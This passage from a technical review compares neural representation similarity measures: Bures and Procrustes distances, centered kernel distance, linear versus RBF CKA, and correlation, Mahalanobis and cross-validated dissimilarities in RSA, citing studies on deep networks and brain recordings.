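B(K_X, K_Y)²  =  tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2 tr[ (K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½ ]
```

Here K^½ is the matrix square root, which has no negative eigenvalues and gives K when multiplied by itself.

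This formula agrees with the one for Procrustes distance, ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 Σ s_i. The first two terms match because tr XXᵀ = ‖X‖². The last term matches too. Moving a factor from one end of a matrix product to the other leaves the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, so K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K_X K_Y = XXᵀYYᵀ, and therefore as YᵀXXᵀY. This matrix is YᵀX times its own transpose, so its eigenvalues are the s_i². Summing their square roots gives Σ s_i.

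The Bures formula can compare layers of different widths directly, because kernel matrices are n × n whatever the width. Williams and colleagues had padded the narrower layer with zeros or reduced both layers to the same number of principal components. Known results from quantum information theory and optimal transport guarantee that the Bures distance obeys the triangle inequality. In quantum information theory, the formula's last term measures how hard it is to distinguish two quantum states. The *soft matching distance* also uses optimal transport, but it moves mass between units, whereas the Bures distance is the transport distance between two Gaussian distributions with covariances K_X and K_Y.

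The identity also shows how Procrustes differs from CKA. Both compare the same two kernel matrices, but CKA treats them as lists of numbers in Euclidean space, where most points aren't kernel matrices. If we go from K_B to K_A and continue half as far again, we reach 1.5K_A − 0.5K_B, which has a negative eigenvalue and so can't come from any representation. Harvey and colleagues note that such extrapolation occurs when researchers optimise CKA by gradient descent. They say that whether the Euclidean geometry is good enough depends on the application, and don't conclude that the Bures geometry is always better.

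They also derive limits on how far the two scores can diverge. If r_X and r_Y are the ranks of the kernel matrices, then

```
CKA / √(r_X r_Y)  ≤  (Procrustes similarity)²  ≤  min(r_X, r_Y) · CKA
```

The limits coincide for matrices of rank 1, but for two matrices of rank 100 with a CKA of 0.5, they allow a Procrustes similarity anywhere from 0.07 to 1.

### Centered Kernel Distance

All these distances come from a limited sample of stimuli, and in brains also from a limited sample of neurons. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, study a metric whose sampling error is easier to analyse than that of CKA or Procrustes. They divide each linear kernel matrix by the number of units, center it and take the ordinary Euclidean distance:

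```
CKD(X, Y)   =  (1/n) · ‖ C(XXᵀ/p)C − C(YYᵀ/q)C ‖

CKD(X, Y)²  =  HSIC(X, X) + HSIC(Y, Y) − 2 HSIC(X, Y)
```

HSIC here uses the rescaled kernel matrices and divides by n² instead of (n − 1)². CKD adds and subtracts the same three terms that CKA combines in a ratio. CKD is also proportional to the distance between centered RDMs of squared Euclidean distances, so the results apply to that form of RSA. Harvey and co-workers had already studied this distance in 2024 under another name and linked it to the average difference between linearly decoded signals.

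In the four-stimulus example, CKD is 0.18 from A to AB, 0.18 from AB to B and 0.35 from A to B. AB is again exactly halfway between A and B. Unlike angular CKA, CKD is a distance in a flat space, so any collection of networks can be given exact Euclidean coordinates.

#### An estimate that is right on average

An estimator is *unbiased* if it gives the true value on average over repeated samples. The formula above is biased on a sample because it compares some stimuli and units with themselves, which adds spuriously large terms. Xiong and colleagues combine two existing corrections that skip these terms to get an unbiased estimate of CKD².

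They also prove that no such estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. Their argument works with the profiles a and b. Suppose every neuron in one brain area has profile a. In the other area, a fraction r of the neurons have profile a and the rest have profile b. Then the true values are

```
CKA                  =  r / √(r² + (1 − r)²)
squared Procrustes   =  2 − 2√r
CKD²                 =  2(1 − r)² / n²
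```

where the Procrustes formula uses kernel matrices divided by the number of units. Now record q neurons at random from the second area. The only information about r is how many of them have profile a. The probability of each possible count is a polynomial in r, so the average value of any estimator is a polynomial in r too. CKA and squared Procrustes distance aren't polynomials in r, so no estimator can match them on average across a range of values. CKD² is one, of degree 2.

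The result applies to CKD², but the triangle inequality holds for CKD itself, and taking the square root reintroduces some bias. Sampling error can also make estimates of CKD² negative or inconsistent with the triangle inequality. For a collection of networks, Xiong and colleagues therefore estimate the table of HSIC values between all pairs and set its negative eigenvalues to zero. This restores a valid metric and gives the coordinates directly. It slightly biases the individual estimates, but the corrected table is never further overall from the true one than the uncorrected table.

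#### How many stimuli and neurons are needed

The main theorem limits the variance of the estimate:

```
Var  ≤  constant · ( CKD² · ε + ε² ),     ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q
```

The constant depends on how extreme the units' responses can be. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the stimulus space, so natural images aren't inherently harder than simple gratings. The bound is also tighter for similar representations, because its first term shrinks as CKD shrinks.

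Because ε is a sum, it tends to be smaller when the numbers of stimuli and neurons are balanced. With 1,000 stimuli and 50 neurons from each area, ε is 0.041. Ten times as many stimuli would reduce it only to 0.0401, while 100 stimuli and 100 neurons from each area would give 0.03.

By contrast, Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* that overfitting can make the usual estimate of Procrustes distance far too low for dissimilar networks. In their worst case, doubling the number of units requires at least twice as many stimuli for the same accuracy, and their upper bound allows for four times as many. They propose an estimator with less bias but more variance. Their results differ from those for CKD partly because they want the distance between two fixed sets of units, whereas Xiong and colleagues treat the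 units as a sample from a larger population, so additional units give them more data.

Xiong and colleagues tested the predicted rate in several settings. Increasing the number of input dimensions from 10 to 100 to 1,000 didn't make estimation harder in random one-layer networks. The variance followed the same pattern in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, both for ImageNet pictures and for images from a different collection, and in recordings from three visual areas in two monkeys. When they compared four networks and six of these recordings together, samples with similar numbers of images and units ranked the distances about as well as, or better than, samples with far more of one than the other.

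Noise that varies between presentations of a stimulus needn't bias the estimate. An unbiased estimate needs only one presentation of each stimulus if the noise is independent across neurons, but two if neurons share noise, as they often do in the brain.

The theorem is less useful for planning a particular experiment. Xiong and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so the bound gives a rate but no realistic error bar. To get error bars, they recommend resampling stimuli and neurons together, except when CKD is close to zero, because the method is unreliable there. The theorem also assumes that the recorded neurons are an independent random sample, which is not true of recordings from a single patch of cortex.

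Xiong and colleagues say they aren't arguing that CKD is better than other measures, and they support using several measures together. They name CKD's sensitivity to scale as a possible drawback. Doubling every activation in AB gives a CKD of 0.53 between the original and the doubled version, which is more than the 0.35 between A and B, even though A and B have nothing in common. Dividing each kernel matrix by its size would remove this effect but bring back the ratio that rules out an unbiased estimate of CKA.

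## How linear and RBF kernels weight large and small distances

Under linear CKA, the dissimilarity between two stimuli is their squared distance. If one pair of stimuli is ten times as far apart as another, its dissimilarity is a hundred times as large. The RBF kernel puts a ceiling on this:

```
k(x_i, x_j) = exp( −d² / (2σ²) )
```

Here d is the Euclidean distance between the two activation patterns and σ is the *bandwidth*. The kernel k is 1 for identical patterns and falls towards 0 as d grows, so the corresponding dissimilarity, 2 − 2k, never exceeds 2.

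Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between stimuli. All bandwidths below are in units of that median. The last four columns of the table give the dissimilarity of a pair at various distances, relative to that of a pair at the median distance.

| Kernel | Kernel value at the median | A quarter of the median | Half the median | Twice the median | Ten times the median |
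| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RBF, σ = 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1.76 | 1.84 |
| Linear | – | 0.06 | 0.25 | 4 | 100 |

With σ = 0.2, only close neighbours stand out as similar under the RBF kernel, and a typical pair is as dissimilar as the most distant one. With σ = 0.8, the RBF kernel roughly follows the linear kernel at short distances but levels off at long ones.

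Setting the bandwidth σ to a fraction of the median distance also makes the score independent of the overall scale of the activations. Doubling every activation doubles the median, and therefore σ, so every kernel value stays the same. With a fixed σ, doubling the activations would have the same effect as halving σ. Each layer has its own median, so the two layers can be on different scales. Like linear CKA, RBF CKA is unchanged by rotations and translations.

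### What a narrow bandwidth adds and loses

In the four-stimulus example, an RBF kernel can detect the profile c = (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which groups the dog photograph with the car drawing, but a linear kernel can't. The profile is twice the product of a and b, so AB determines it, but no weighted sum of AB's two units produces it.

| Pair | Linear | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
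| AB and [a] | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| AB and [c] | 0 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Linear CKA detects no similarity between AB and [c]. RBF CKA detects their nonlinear relation, but as the bandwidth σ shrinks, it stops distinguishing that relation from the much simpler one between AB and [a]. At σ = 0.2, the two RBF CKA scores are equal to five decimal places.

This happens because the kernel matrix of AB has become the identity matrix, in which each stimulus resembles only itself. A small enough bandwidth does the same to any layer that gives every stimulus a different pattern, so two such layers have a CKA of 1 even if they are unrelated. A debiased estimator avoids this false match by leaving out the diagonal, but the values left to compare are all near zero.

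### Why a wide bandwidth gives linear CKA

At the other extreme, RBF CKA turns into linear CKA. For small u, exp(−u) is 1 − u plus an error of order u². Let D be the matrix of squared distances and **1** the column of ones. When σ is large,

```
K_RBF = 11ᵀ − D/(2σ²) + terms of order 1/σ⁴
```

Centering removes the constant matrix **11**ᵀ. It also turns D into −2 times the centered linear kernel matrix, by the identity that connects RSA with CKA. Therefore

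```
C K_RBF C = (1/σ²) · C K_lin C + terms of order 1/σ⁴
```

The cosine cancels the factor 1/σ², so RBF CKA equals linear CKA up to an error of order 1/σ². In the example, the score for AB and [c] falls from 0.044 at σ = 2 to 0.011 at σ = 4, so doubling the bandwidth divides the error by four.

Alvarez (2023), in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows, and shows that this fails without centering. With two stimuli, there is only one distance, and dividing by the median sets it to 1 in every layer. Uncentered RBF alignment is then 1 at any bandwidth, while uncentered linear alignment can be 3/√14, or about 0.80. With more stimuli, every entry of the uncentered RBF kernel matrix approaches 1 as σ grows, so the alignment between any two networks also approaches 1.

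How large σ has to be depends on the most distant pair, because the expansion must hold for that pair too. Alvarez defines the *eccentricity* ρ of a layer as its largest distance divided by its median distance, and takes the larger value of the two layers. For σ of at least ρ/2, the gap between RBF and linear CKA is at most

```
constant · (ρ/σ)²
```

The constant is the same for all representations, but Alvarez doesn't give its value, so we can't tell from the bound how large the gap is in a particular case.

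Alvarez tested the prediction on 12 small data sets by comparing the first and last hidden layers of fully connected networks. He trained each configuration 50 times and used bandwidths from 1/16 to 256. At large bandwidths, the gap shrank in proportion to 1/σ², as predicted. The bandwidth at which this pattern began had a correlation of 0.85 with eccentricity.

In the networks with two hidden layers, the mean relative difference between linear and RBF scores stayed below 10% for every σ of 1 or more. At σ = 0.25 and below, it exceeded 20% for several classification data sets, and 70% for one of them in wide networks. Alvarez concludes that anyone who wants a nonlinear comparison should choose σ below ρ, but on most of the regression data sets the two kernels gave similar scores at every σ.

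Eccentricity (ρ) usually fell as networks got wider, because distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly equal. The exception was a data set of 2,001 examples in which eight moved further from the rest as width increased, raising ρ from about 15 to 25. A few stimuli can therefore determine whether the choice of kernel matters.

*Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and kernel PCA* (Alvarez, 2026), a follow-up, explains the limit geometrically. An RBF kernel value is the dot product of two stimuli after they are mapped into a space with infinitely many dimensions. The squared distance in that space is 2 − 2k, which is close to d²/σ² for wide bandwidths, so the mapped stimuli are nearly a scaled-down copy of the original ones. Other methods that depend on this geometry should then give linear results too, and Alvarez proves this for kernel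 PCA, a nonlinear form of principal component analysis. The relative error in the distances is at most (ρ/σ)² times the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest nonzero one. Near-duplicate stimuli make that ratio large, which weakens the guarantee.

### Where the two kernels have agreed

Kornblith and colleagues tested RBF CKA on matching layers across ten separately trained networks. It matched 80.6% of layers correctly at σ = 0.2, 99.1% at 0.4 and 99.3% at 0.8, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. Both kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear one by default, as did most later work.

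Linear and RBF CKA probably agreed here because corresponding layers in these small networks were similar enough at both short and long distances for either kernel to match them. The large-bandwidth limit doesn't explain the agreement. All three bandwidths were below 1 and eccentricity is never below 1, so RBF CKA could have differed from linear CKA.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 pretrained vision models on 23 data sets. When each model pair's similarity was averaged over the data sets, linear CKA correlated strongly with RBF CKA at σ = 0.2. This is surprising for such a narrow bandwidth and suggests that models that agree about close neighbours also tend to agree about the overall layout.

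However, Ciernik and colleagues first scaled every activation pattern to length one. This made the linear kernel a cosine similarity and prevented any stimulus from having an unusually large activation, so the kernels were more likely to agree.

The narrow bandwidth also needed more data. On ImageNet, most versions of CKA gave stable scores with 10,000 images, but RBF CKA at σ = 0.2 needed 30,000. Even then, its scores varied slightly more across random subsets than those of linear CKA with 10,000. This is probably because the narrow kernel responds mainly to close neighbours, and few images in a small sample have any.

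### How a few images can dominate linear CKA

Suppose 10,000 stimuli have centered activation patterns of length 1, spread evenly over ten orthogonal directions. The squared entries of their linear kernel matrix add up to about 10⁷. One more stimulus with a pattern of length L adds L⁴ through its diagonal entry alone, which matches that total at L = 56. If a hundred added stimuli have patterns of length L in the same direction, they match it at only L = 5.6, because they fill 100² entries with about L² each.

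Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found such groups in ordinary trained networks in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*. Their earlier work used linear CKA to compare all the layers within a network. In networks very wide or deep for the size of their training set, a long run of layers had nearly identical representations, which appeared as a bright square in the table of scores. But the same layers looked very different in a network trained from another seed.

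In this *block structure*, one principal component accounts for most of the variance in each layer. Linear CKA weights components by variance, so it reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first components. Nguyen and colleagues projected the test images onto this component and found that a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These *dominant* images shared a background colour, which was blue in one 164-layer network and white in another trained from a different seed. Filling the whole image with the background colour made the activations even larger.

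Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the block in all three 164-layer networks examined, and removing 1% was enough in one of them. The high scores therefore accurately reflected where the variance lay, but they didn't show that the layers had similar representations of most images. The low scores between seeds have a similar explanation, since each network had its own dominant images.

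The dominant component wasn't needed for accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever a layer's first principal component explained more than 20% of its variance. The block disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. For their widest network on CIFAR-100, it rose from 80.5% to 81.1%.

They then recomputed the comparisons with a cosine kernel, which divides each dot product by the lengths of the two patterns, and with RBF kernels at six bandwidths from 0.2 to 10. In a small network, the tables of scores looked similar with every kernel. In a wide network and a deep network, the tables differed considerably, and the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks.

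Each kernel responds to the dominant images in its own way:

- In the linear kernel matrix, the similarities among dominant images outweigh everything else.
- The cosine kernel ignores length, so it shows two groups. Images within each group are similar, and images from different groups are not.
- The RBF kernel makes dominant images dissimilar to all others, including one another. They point in the same direction but have different lengths, so they are far apart.

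Without the dominant images, no kernel produced large blocks, and most of the disagreement between kernels disappeared. This fits Alvarez's bound, because a few distant images raise the largest distance much more than the median, which raises ρ. The result also limits what the layer-matching test can establish about kernels, since the choice of kernel matters least in small networks.

### Moving some of the stimuli

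Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derived how far linear CKA can fall when part of a layer moves. Take a centered layer X, and make a copy in which a fraction f of the stimuli shift by the same distance in the same direction. As that distance grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

```
f/(1 − f)  ·  ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x_i‖²)  ·  √PR

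PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²
```

Here m is the mean pattern of the shifted stimuli before the move, and the λ_i are the variances of X along its principal components. The *participation ratio* PR measures the effective number of dimensions. It is 1 if one component has all the variance and p if p components share it equally.

After a large enough shift, the copy's kernel matrix reflects only which stimuli moved and which stayed. The limit therefore measures how strongly the original layer already separated those two groups. With 10,000 stimuli and a PR of 10, moving one stimulus of typical original length gives a limit of √10/9,999, or about 0.0003, even though the other 9,999 stimuli haven't changed.

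The shift may not affect the network either, because the next layer's output stays the same if its weights are orthogonal to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues tested a related case in a network trained on CIFAR-10 by moving the representations of one class of images in a direction that kept the classes linearly separable. The same linear classifier was more than 90% accurate before and after the move, but linear CKA quickly fell to 0. Moving a single image's representation also lowered CKA, but only after a much larger shift.

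An RBF kernel should be less sensitive than a linear kernel to one distant image. Moving that image changes only one row and one column of the kernel matrix, each entry by at most 1. But moving a larger group can still lower CKA sharply. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away from the other. CKA between the original and shifted points fell below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with RBF kernels at σ = 0.5 and 1. Half of the points had moved together, so the kernel matrix acquired a strong two-group pattern that was barely present before.

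At σ = 0.2, the score stayed the same. In 1,000 dimensions, almost all pairs of points in a cube are about equally far apart, so at this bandwidth the kernel matrix is close to the identity both before and after the move. Two unrelated clouds of points would also have scored close to 1, so the unchanged score probably doesn't show robustness. Davari and colleagues consider this bandwidth much less informative than wider ones.

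They also trained networks to produce chosen CKA scores. They started from a CIFAR-10 network with 85.9% accuracy and continued training it with two losses, one that kept its outputs close to the original outputs and another that pushed the CKA scores between layers towards a target. The table shows the accuracy afterwards.

| Kernel | First and last layers made similar | All layers made similar | All layers made dissimilar |
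| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| RBF, σ = 0.2 | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| RBF, σ = 0.4 | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| RBF, σ = 0.8 | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |

With the linear kernel, the table of scores could be made to resemble a Christmas tree or a sword with a loss of at most 0.6 points of accuracy. Wide networks could also be given the scores of a narrow one, again with little change in accuracy. In the network optimised to make all its layers similar under linear CKA, the representations of some images from a single class had moved far away from those of the other images. This is the change that the theorem describes, although the optimiser was not set up to produce it.

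RBF CKA was almost as easy to manipulate as linear CKA. Accuracy fell substantially only when the manipulation made all layers dissimilar at σ = 0.4, which is weak evidence that the score reflects the network's behavior more closely at a moderate bandwidth.

These networks were trained to produce misleading scores, and Davari and colleagues acknowledge that such transformations may never arise in many applications. But the dominant images show that ordinary training can produce a similar problem, at least in large networks trained on small data sets.

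### What would settle the choice

For a given pair of networks, a researcher can first compute linear CKA, and RBF CKA at a few bandwidths between about 0.4 and 1. If the conclusions agree, the choice of kernel makes no practical difference. If they don't, the researcher can check the eccentricity and the lengths of the activation patterns to see whether a few stimuli are responsible, then test this by recomputing the scores without those stimuli.

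If the disagreement disappears, the remaining question is whether the stimuli behind it matter. A network's strong reaction to images with blue backgrounds may be important, in which case removing those images or limiting their influence would hide it. If the backgrounds are incidental, a linear score mostly describes a small part of the data. Reporting the scores with and without those images would let readers see both results.

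If the disagreement persists, the networks differ in how they arrange stimuli at short and long distances. The choice of kernel then depends on the purpose of the comparison. A study of how networks separate similar bird species needs enough images that lie close together and a kernel that responds to short distances. The linear kernel may be enough for a study of broad categories such as animals and vehicles.

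Choosing a general default kernel would take a different experiment. It would need networks whose behaviour differs by known amounts, including some with dominant images, and would test which kernel's scores best predict those differences on new networks. The penalised networks of Nguyen and colleagues would be useful here because they match the ordinary ones in accuracy but lack the block structure. The experiment could also include other kernels, since Kornblith and colleagues left open whether a third would do better than linear and RBF.

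## Correlation, Euclidean and noise-normalised dissimilarities

The RBF kernel reweights Euclidean distances, but many RSA studies don't start from Euclidean distances. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used correlation distances in their RDMs, and Pearson correlation is still the default in neuroscience, according to *Measures of Neural Similarity* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2019). The choice of distance can reverse which of two stimuli looks more similar to a third.

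### Definitions and an order reversal

Let x and y be the activation patterns of two stimuli in the same representation, and let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of each pattern over its units. The common dissimilarities are

```
squared Euclidean     ‖x − y‖²
Euclidean             ‖x − y‖
cosine                1 − x·y / (‖x‖ · ‖y‖)
correlation           1 − (x − x̄)·(y − ȳ) / (‖x − x̄‖ · ‖y − ȳ‖)
squared Mahalanobis   (x − y) Σ⁻¹ (x − y)ᵀ
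```

Correlation distance is the cosine distance between two patterns after subtracting each pattern's mean. In the Mahalanobis distance, Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurement noise, with each unit's noise variance on the diagonal and the noise covariances between units off the diagonal. Multiplying every pattern by Σ^(−1/2), which is called *noise normalisation*, and then taking the squared Euclidean distance gives the squared Mahalanobis distance. Multivariate noise normalisation uses the whole matrix, while the univariate version uses only the diagonal and so divides each unit's response by the standard deviation of its noise.

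Take the pattern (1, 2, 3) and compare it with two others:

| Dissimilarity | From (1, 2, 3) to (2, 4, 6) | From (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared Euclidean | 14 | 8 |
| Euclidean | 3.74 | 2.83 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.29 |
| Correlation | 0 | 2 |
| Squared Mahalanobis, independent noise with variances 1, 4 and 9 | 3 | 4.44 |

Under Euclidean distance, (3, 2, 1) is closer to (1, 2, 3) than (2, 4, 6) is. Under correlation distance, (3, 2, 1) is as far from (1, 2, 3) as possible, and (2, 4, 6) has distance zero because it is the same pattern at twice the strength. In the last row, the Mahalanobis distance also reverses the Euclidean order, because most of the difference between (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) is in the two noisiest units, which this distance weights less.

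### Which changes each dissimilarity ignores

In *Estimating representational dissimilarity measures*, Walther (2014) gives a simplified contrast between the two main options, in which Euclidean distance is unaffected by baseline shifts and correlation distance is unaffected by differences in scaling.

| Dissimilarity | Rotation | Same vector added to every pattern | Each pattern rescaled separately | Invertible linear map |
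| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Euclidean | Ignored | Ignored | Changes it | Changes it |
| Cosine | Ignored | Changes it | Ignored | Changes it |
| Correlation | Changes it, in general | Changes it, unless the shift is equal in all units | Ignored | Changes it |
| Mahalanobis | Ignored | Ignored | Changes it | Ignored, if the noise goes through the same map |

Correlation distance is the only one of these dissimilarities that can change when activation space is rotated. It subtracts each pattern's mean over units, which removes the direction in which all units rise and fall together. Permuting the units leaves that direction unchanged, but most rotations put a different signal there.

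In the four-stimulus example, rotating AB by 45 degrees makes the average of the two units a/√2. Subtracting each pattern's mean therefore removes the dog-car signal, and the correlation RDM is 0 between the two photographs, 0 between the two drawings and 2 for every other pair. Flipping the sign of the second unit, which is also a rotation in the sense used here, changes the average to b/√2, and the correlation RDM then groups dogs with dogs and cars with cars. In AB itself, the dog photograph activates both units equally, so its correlation with any other pattern is undefined. The Euclidean RDM is the same in all three cases.

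Deleting one direction removes half the dimensions when there are two units, but only one in 500 in a layer of 500 units. The effect is usually smaller in the larger layer, but it can still matter if much of the activity lies along the deleted direction. This is likely in layers with rectified units because none of their activations is negative. Anyone who uses correlation distance should therefore not describe the analysis as rotation-invariant.

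For the Mahalanobis distance, suppose an invertible matrix A transforms the recorded activity, noise included. The noise covariance becomes AᵀΣA, and

```
(x − y)A · (AᵀΣA)⁻¹ · Aᵀ(x − y)ᵀ  =  (x − y) Σ⁻¹ (x − y)ᵀ
```

So doubling the gain on one electrode doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance, since it doubles the signal and the noise together. But if noise enters after the map, shrinking the photograph-drawing unit to a tenth and then adding equal noise to both units makes photographs harder to tell from drawings, and the Mahalanobis distance falls.

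### Correlation distance as a kernel

Let z be a pattern after subtracting its mean over units and scaling it to length one. Then z_i·z_j is the correlation r_ij between two patterns, and

```
‖z_i − z_j‖²  =  1 + 1 − 2 z_i·z_j  =  2 (1 − r_ij)
```

Correlation distance is half the squared Euclidean distance between normalised patterns, so by the equivalence of CKA and centered RSA, using it in RSA amounts to using correlation as the kernel in CKA. Cosine distance likewise corresponds to the cosine kernel that Nguyen and colleagues tried. Normalising every activation pattern before computing CKA is the same choice as using an angle-based distance in RSA.

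Correlation distance, like 1 − CKA, is half of a squared distance, so it can violate the triangle inequality.

### Should overall activation count?

Suppose a picture evokes the same pattern at high contrast as at low contrast, only stronger. Correlation distance removes this difference in strength, which is a nuisance if the research question is about what the picture shows. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues link the choice of distance to how a brain region might process its inputs. Pearson correlation should fit well if the region normalises them, for example through cells that inhibit one another, while Euclidean distance should fit better if the region matches them to a rigid template.

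But response strength can also be the signal. *Representation of navigational affordances and ego-motion in the occipital place area*, a study of a visual cortex region, used Euclidean distance because it captures both the spatial pattern and the overall strength of activation, while correlation distance captures only the pattern. If a region responds to two kinds of stimuli with the same pattern but twice as strongly to one of them, correlation distance does not capture the difference.

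Normalising also causes a practical problem when a stimulus barely activates a region. The pattern is then mostly noise, and scaling it to length one amplifies that noise. The stimulus ends up at a correlation distance of about 1 from every other stimulus, which could be mistaken for a distinctive representation. Under Euclidean distance, by contrast, two stimuli that both evoke almost no response are close together.

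I don't think either default is safe without a look at the strengths themselves.

 The average length of the patterns in each stimulus category shows whether the two distances are likely to disagree.

### What a shared response does to correlations

Adding 10 to the first unit's response to every stimulus changes the patterns (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) to (11, 2, 3) and (13, 2, 1). Their squared Euclidean distance is still 8, but their correlation distance falls from 2, the maximum, to 0.016. A single unit with a high baseline can therefore make opposite patterns look nearly identical under correlation distance.

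Guggenmos, Sterzer and Cichy (2018), in *Multivariate pattern analysis for MEG*, found this effect in real recordings. Sixteen people viewed 92 pictures of objects in two sessions while 306 magnetoencephalography (MEG) sensors recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. The average correlation distance was 1 before a picture appeared, as expected from random patterns. It fell after the picture appeared, at the same time as classifiers became able to tell the pictures apart. Every picture evoked some of the same response, and this common part dominated the correlations.

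The obvious remedy is to subtract the mean pattern over all stimuli, but this introduces an artefact. The n remaining patterns add up to zero. If they also have equal lengths and each has mean zero over units, then

```
0 = ‖Σ z_i‖² = n + n(n − 1) · (average r)      so      average r = −1/(n − 1)
```

The average correlation distance is then n/(n − 1), whatever the data. This is 1.01 for 92 stimuli and 1.33 for four, and with two stimuli the distance is always 2. Guggenmos and colleagues found distances above 1 even before the pictures appeared. The distance between two stimuli then also depends on which other stimuli are in the set.

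The same subtraction is harmless in linear CKA, which relies on Euclidean distances. With correlation distance, subtracting the mean pattern before normalising gives a different result from centering the finished RDM.

Guggenmos and colleagues also suggest correcting the distance between different stimuli by subtracting the average distance between repeated measurements of one stimulus. With this correction, correlation distance rose after picture onset, as Euclidean distance did. Ritchie, Lee Masson and colleagues (2021), in *The unreliable influence of multivariate noise normalization*, chose not to subtract the mean pattern from their brain scans, although they call doing so common practice. In a preliminary check, subtracting it made no appreciable difference after multivariate noise normalisation.

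### Why noisy distances come out too large

Two identical patterns look different after noisy measurement, so a true distance of zero gives a positive estimate. Write δ for the true difference between two patterns and e for the noise in the measured difference. Measuring the difference twice, in separate data sets A and B, allows a second way of estimating its squared length:

```
one data set:    (δ + e)·(δ + e)       =  ‖δ‖² + 2 δ·e + ‖e‖²
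two data sets:   (δ + e_A)·(δ + e_B)   =  ‖δ‖² + δ·e_A + δ·e_B + e_A·e_B
```

The terms with a single e average out over repeated experiments, but ‖e‖² is never negative and stays. In the second line, e_A·e_B also averages zero if the noise in the two data sets is independent. This is the *cross-validated* distance. Its noise-normalised form is the *crossnobis* distance:

```
(x − y)_A Σ⁻¹ (x − y)_Bᵀ     averaged over ways of splitting the data
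```

The upward bias often differs between pairs of stimuli, which does more harm to many comparisons than a uniform bias would. A stimulus with half as many usable trials has twice the noise variance in its average pattern, which inflates all its distances. Noise can also be correlated between stimuli that follow one another closely in the scanner, which makes them look more alike. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated four conditions with no signal, only noise with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbouring conditions, and tested which of the groupings in D_A and D_B, from the four-stimulus example, fitted better. With ordinary distances, compared by Pearson correlation, the grouping in D_A, which puts neighbouring conditions together, fitted better in 76.8% of simulations. With cross-validated distances, each grouping fitted better half the time.

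Cross-validation makes the estimate noisier. If the true distance is zero, it doubles the variance with two repeated measurements and raises it by 11% with ten. The relative increase is smaller for pairs that differ. Cross-validated estimates can also be negative, so they are not metrics, as Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*. But they have a meaningful zero, so one can test whether two stimuli differ at all, or whether one distance is twice another.

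In the MEG recordings, the ordinary Euclidean distance stayed high from about 100 milliseconds after picture onset, even as classifiers got worse at telling the pictures apart. The cross-validated distance declined along with classifier accuracy.

Noise instead pulls correlation distance towards 1. If half the variance of each pattern is noise, a true correlation of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.4, and the distance grows from 0.2 to 0.6. Cross-validation can correct this too, but the formula then divides by an estimated variance that may be tiny or negative. Guggenmos and colleagues therefore set lower limits on the variances and the denominator, and restricted the result to between 0 and 2.

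Splitting the data can also exclude differences that appear in only one session. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* did this when computing crossnobis distances between the activity patterns of different fingers, multiplying the pattern differences from one session by those from another. Classifiers were close to 100% correct on these data, so their accuracy could not show which fingers had more similar patterns.

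### Do better distances give more reliable RDMs?

A common test of reliability is to compute an RDM from each half of the data and correlate the two. Walther's slides preview a comparison of dissimilarity measures, published as *Reliability of dissimilarity measures for multi-voxel pattern analysis* (2016). It used simulations and four data sets from functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through blood oxygenation. Euclidean, Mahalanobis and correlation distances were all substantially more reliable than pairwise classifier accuracy, partly because accuracy records only whether each answer was right, not how clear it was. Multivariate noise normalisation improved every measure. The paper recommends crossnobis over both correlation distance and classifier accuracy.

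Guggenmos and colleagues reached similar conclusions for MEG, based on reliability between sessions. They recommend cross-validated Euclidean distance after multivariate noise normalisation. The normalisation alone raised classification accuracy by 5 to 20 percentage points.

Later fMRI results are less encouraging. Ritchie and colleagues reanalysed three experiments, with 10 people viewing 16 gratings, 14 viewing 54 photographs and 21 watching 75 short videos. Multivariate noise normalisation had highly variable effects on reliability, both within and between people. They also cite a 2018 study by Charest, Kriegeskorte and Kay in which normalisation reduced reliability unless it was combined with another method of noise removal, and they advise caution about adding such steps. One possible reason for these results is that the noise covariance is hard to estimate. A region with 500 voxels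 has 125,250 variances and covariances, often too many to estimate reliably from a few hundred scans per run, so researchers shrink the estimate towards a diagonal matrix.

A distance can also be reliable without measuring the right thing. A response common to all stimuli may recur in every session and make an RDM repeatable, even though that response carries little information about how the stimuli differ.

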